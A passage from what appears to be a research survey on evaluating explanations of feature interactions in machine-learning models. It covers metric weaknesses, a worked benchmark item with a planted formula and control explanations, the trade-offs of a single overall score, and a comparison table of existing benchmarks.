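The overlap score passes this check but fails another. For x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the printed formula gives the correct explanation an overlap of only 2/3, because it also counts the links between the two different pairs. Scoring exact matches separately, as the framework already does for contributions, would fix this. Katakam's top-six precision has a related weakness, because only three inputs in the first class have a true importance above zero, and the other half of the correct list is an arbitrary choice from the remaining 17.

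A metric can also fail because explainers can optimise it directly. Zhou and Shah did this by searching for the word ranking with the best deletion and retention scores. They explain that this is possible because the scores depend only on the model and the explanation, and the explainer has access to both. It doesn't have access to a planted answer. In one test, they replaced common words so that, for example, "a" or "the" revealed the label. Although the optimised ranking had the best deletion and retention scores, it put 60 per cent of the planted words in the right top positions, compared with 65 per cent for SHAP.

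They also point out that any explanation method can be turned into a metric by measuring how close other explanations come to it. The original method then automatically gets the best score. Closeness to an exact interaction index is a metric of this kind, so it tests only how accurately a method computes that index. Planted answers also become less useful once published, because developers can tune their methods to them. A benchmark should publish the procedure for generating its test functions and generate new functions for each round.

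The three principles of Rawal and colleagues can also be used to check a metric. The explanation it prefers should be able to change with the input, be able to change with the model, and not depend on unrealistic inputs. Rawal and colleagues show how easily a metric breaks the second principle. For a linear model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, six common metrics give the same score to every explanation in which both importances are positive and the first is larger. Those scores stay the same when the weights change to 0.99 and 0.01, or to 0.02 and 0.01. A metric that used only the ranks of the pairs would have the same defect, which is a reason to score size as well.

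To test the third principle, Rawal and colleagues used models that rely on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates. A good metric should score explanations that name the protected attribute higher than ones that name a harmless decoy. Two metrics based on changing the inputs failed 10 of 20 checks between them, while AXE, the group's prediction test, passed all 10 of its own. But AXE pools the inputs that an explanation names, so it gives the same score to correct and incorrect pairings of the same four features. Their principles are therefore not enough to evaluate explanations of interactions unless the wrong-pair check is added.

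The four-corner difference itself violates the third principle when one of the four combinations of values never occurs in the data. A benchmark can avoid this by including every combination.

### One benchmark item

Suppose ten inputs are each −1 or 1, independently and with equal probability. All 1,024 combinations are equally common. The planted model is

f = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄ + x₅ + 2x₁x₂ − 2x₃x₄.

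The formula has two planted pairs because a test with only one couldn't show whether a method matches inputs to the wrong partners. The additive twin is the same formula without the two products. The declared baseline averages an absent input over −1 and 1, and the declared index is the Shapley interaction index. D for x₁ and x₂ is 2x₁x₂ in every context, so the indices compared earlier all give the same answer. The score is +2 when the two inputs are equal and −2 when they differ, so a method that always reports +2 will have the wrong sign half the time.

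The experimenter then trains ten networks on each formula with different random starting weights. A network's outputs on all 1,024 inputs are enough to calculate its exact interaction scores. These scores, not the formula's, are the correct answers, so a method should not lose points for reporting a small interaction that a twin network has learned. A reported pair counts as a false alarm if the absolute value of its reported score is above 0.25 but that of its exact score is not. This threshold is a twentieth of f's standard deviation of 5.

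Before testing any method, the experimenter runs four control explanations through the metrics. The table shows the results for the formula when every input is 1. All four controls have the correct scores for single inputs. The wrong pairs are (x₁, x₃) with +2 and (x₂, x₄) with −2. R² weights all masks equally.

| Control | Named features that interact | True pairs in top two | Relative squared error | R² |
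|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Right features, wrong pairs | 100% | 0% | 2 | 0.48 |
| Two random pairs, on average | 40% | 4% | 2 | 0.51 |
| No pairs | – | – | 1 | 0.74 |

A benchmark should not count the share of named features that interact towards its result, because that metric, unlike the other three, can't separate correct pairs from wrong ones. An explanation that reports no pairs gets a better relative squared error and R² than one that reports wrong pairs, which is reasonable.

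For each method, the benchmark would then report:

- precision and recall for the two planted pairs
- the share of twin networks with a false alarm
- the share of correct signs and the relative squared error after 64, 256 and 1,024 model calls
- the overlap of the top two pairs when the method explains the same network again
- how closely changes in its scores follow changes in the exact scores across the ten networks
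- the share of failed runs.

Other items can change one property at a time. Replacing 2x₁x₂ with 2x₁x₂x₆ tests a triple. To test correlation, the experimenter can make x₇ equal to x₁ in 95 per cent of cases, which gives a correlation of 0.9, without changing the formula. With marginal replacement, the correct scores for the formula stay the same, so any interaction reported between x₇ and x₂ is an error.

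This item is small, so success on it would be weak evidence that a method works on a model with thousands of inputs. To get closer to real data, Carmichael and Scheirer trained models on data about house prices, credit and reoffending. Each model is a sum of small networks that receive only some of the features, so the contribution of each set of features is known exactly. For an interaction benchmark, the experimenter would also have to check D within each small network, because a network that receives two features doesn't have to combine them.

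### Whether to use one overall score

An overall score requires weights for the different requirements, and the choice of weights can determine which method ranks first. A single score is still convenient for someone who has to choose a method, and Rawal and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks with clear metrics, such as ImageNet for image recognition, have often driven progress in AI.

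Suppose method A finds 95 per cent of planted interactions and raises false alarms on 30 per cent of additive models, while method B finds 80 per cent and raises false alarms on 2 per cent. If recall and the absence of false alarms count equally, B scores 0.89 and A scores 0.83. If recall counts four times as much, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.84. An auditor who will check every reported interaction on the model may prefer A, while a scientist who plans an expensive experiment around each one should prefer B.

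Metrics can disagree about the same explainer. Of the seven explainers in one table by Liu and colleagues, breakDown had the lowest agreement with exact Shapley values but the highest monotonicity. Averaging the metrics would hide this conflict. Averaging scores across explanations can also hide rare but serious failures, and Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer's worst explanation limits its usefulness in high-stakes applications.

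One score for all purposes is therefore hard to defend. A ranking for one stated purpose is easier to justify if methods must first meet minimum standards. For example, a benchmark could exclude methods that falsely report interactions in more than 5 per cent of additive models, then rank the rest by relative squared error after 256 model calls. It should still publish the separate scores so readers with other purposes can make their own rankings.

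The table compares existing resources with the first eight requirements. "Single" means a resource includes the condition but scores only single features, and a dash means no such test was found. The table leaves out Quantus, which supplies metrics but no data, and OpenXAI, whose known answers are the coefficients of linear models. None of the listed resources includes a test with readers.

| Resource | Right sets | False alarms | Sign and size | Orders above two | Kinds of effect | Correlation | Stability | Cost |
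|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *XAI-Units* | single | single | single | single | single | – | single | – |
| Katakam | single | single | – | – | – | – | single | single |
| Liu and colleagues | single | single | single | single | – | single | single | – |
| Carmichael and Scheirer | yes | partly | yes | yes | – | – | – | partly |
| Oh's eight scenarios | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly | – |
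| Archipelago's four functions | yes | partly | – | partly | – | – | – | – |
| Jumelet and Zuidema's language networks | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| *LLM GerryMandering* | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| The shapiq benchmark | partly | – | yes | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| SpanEx | partly | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
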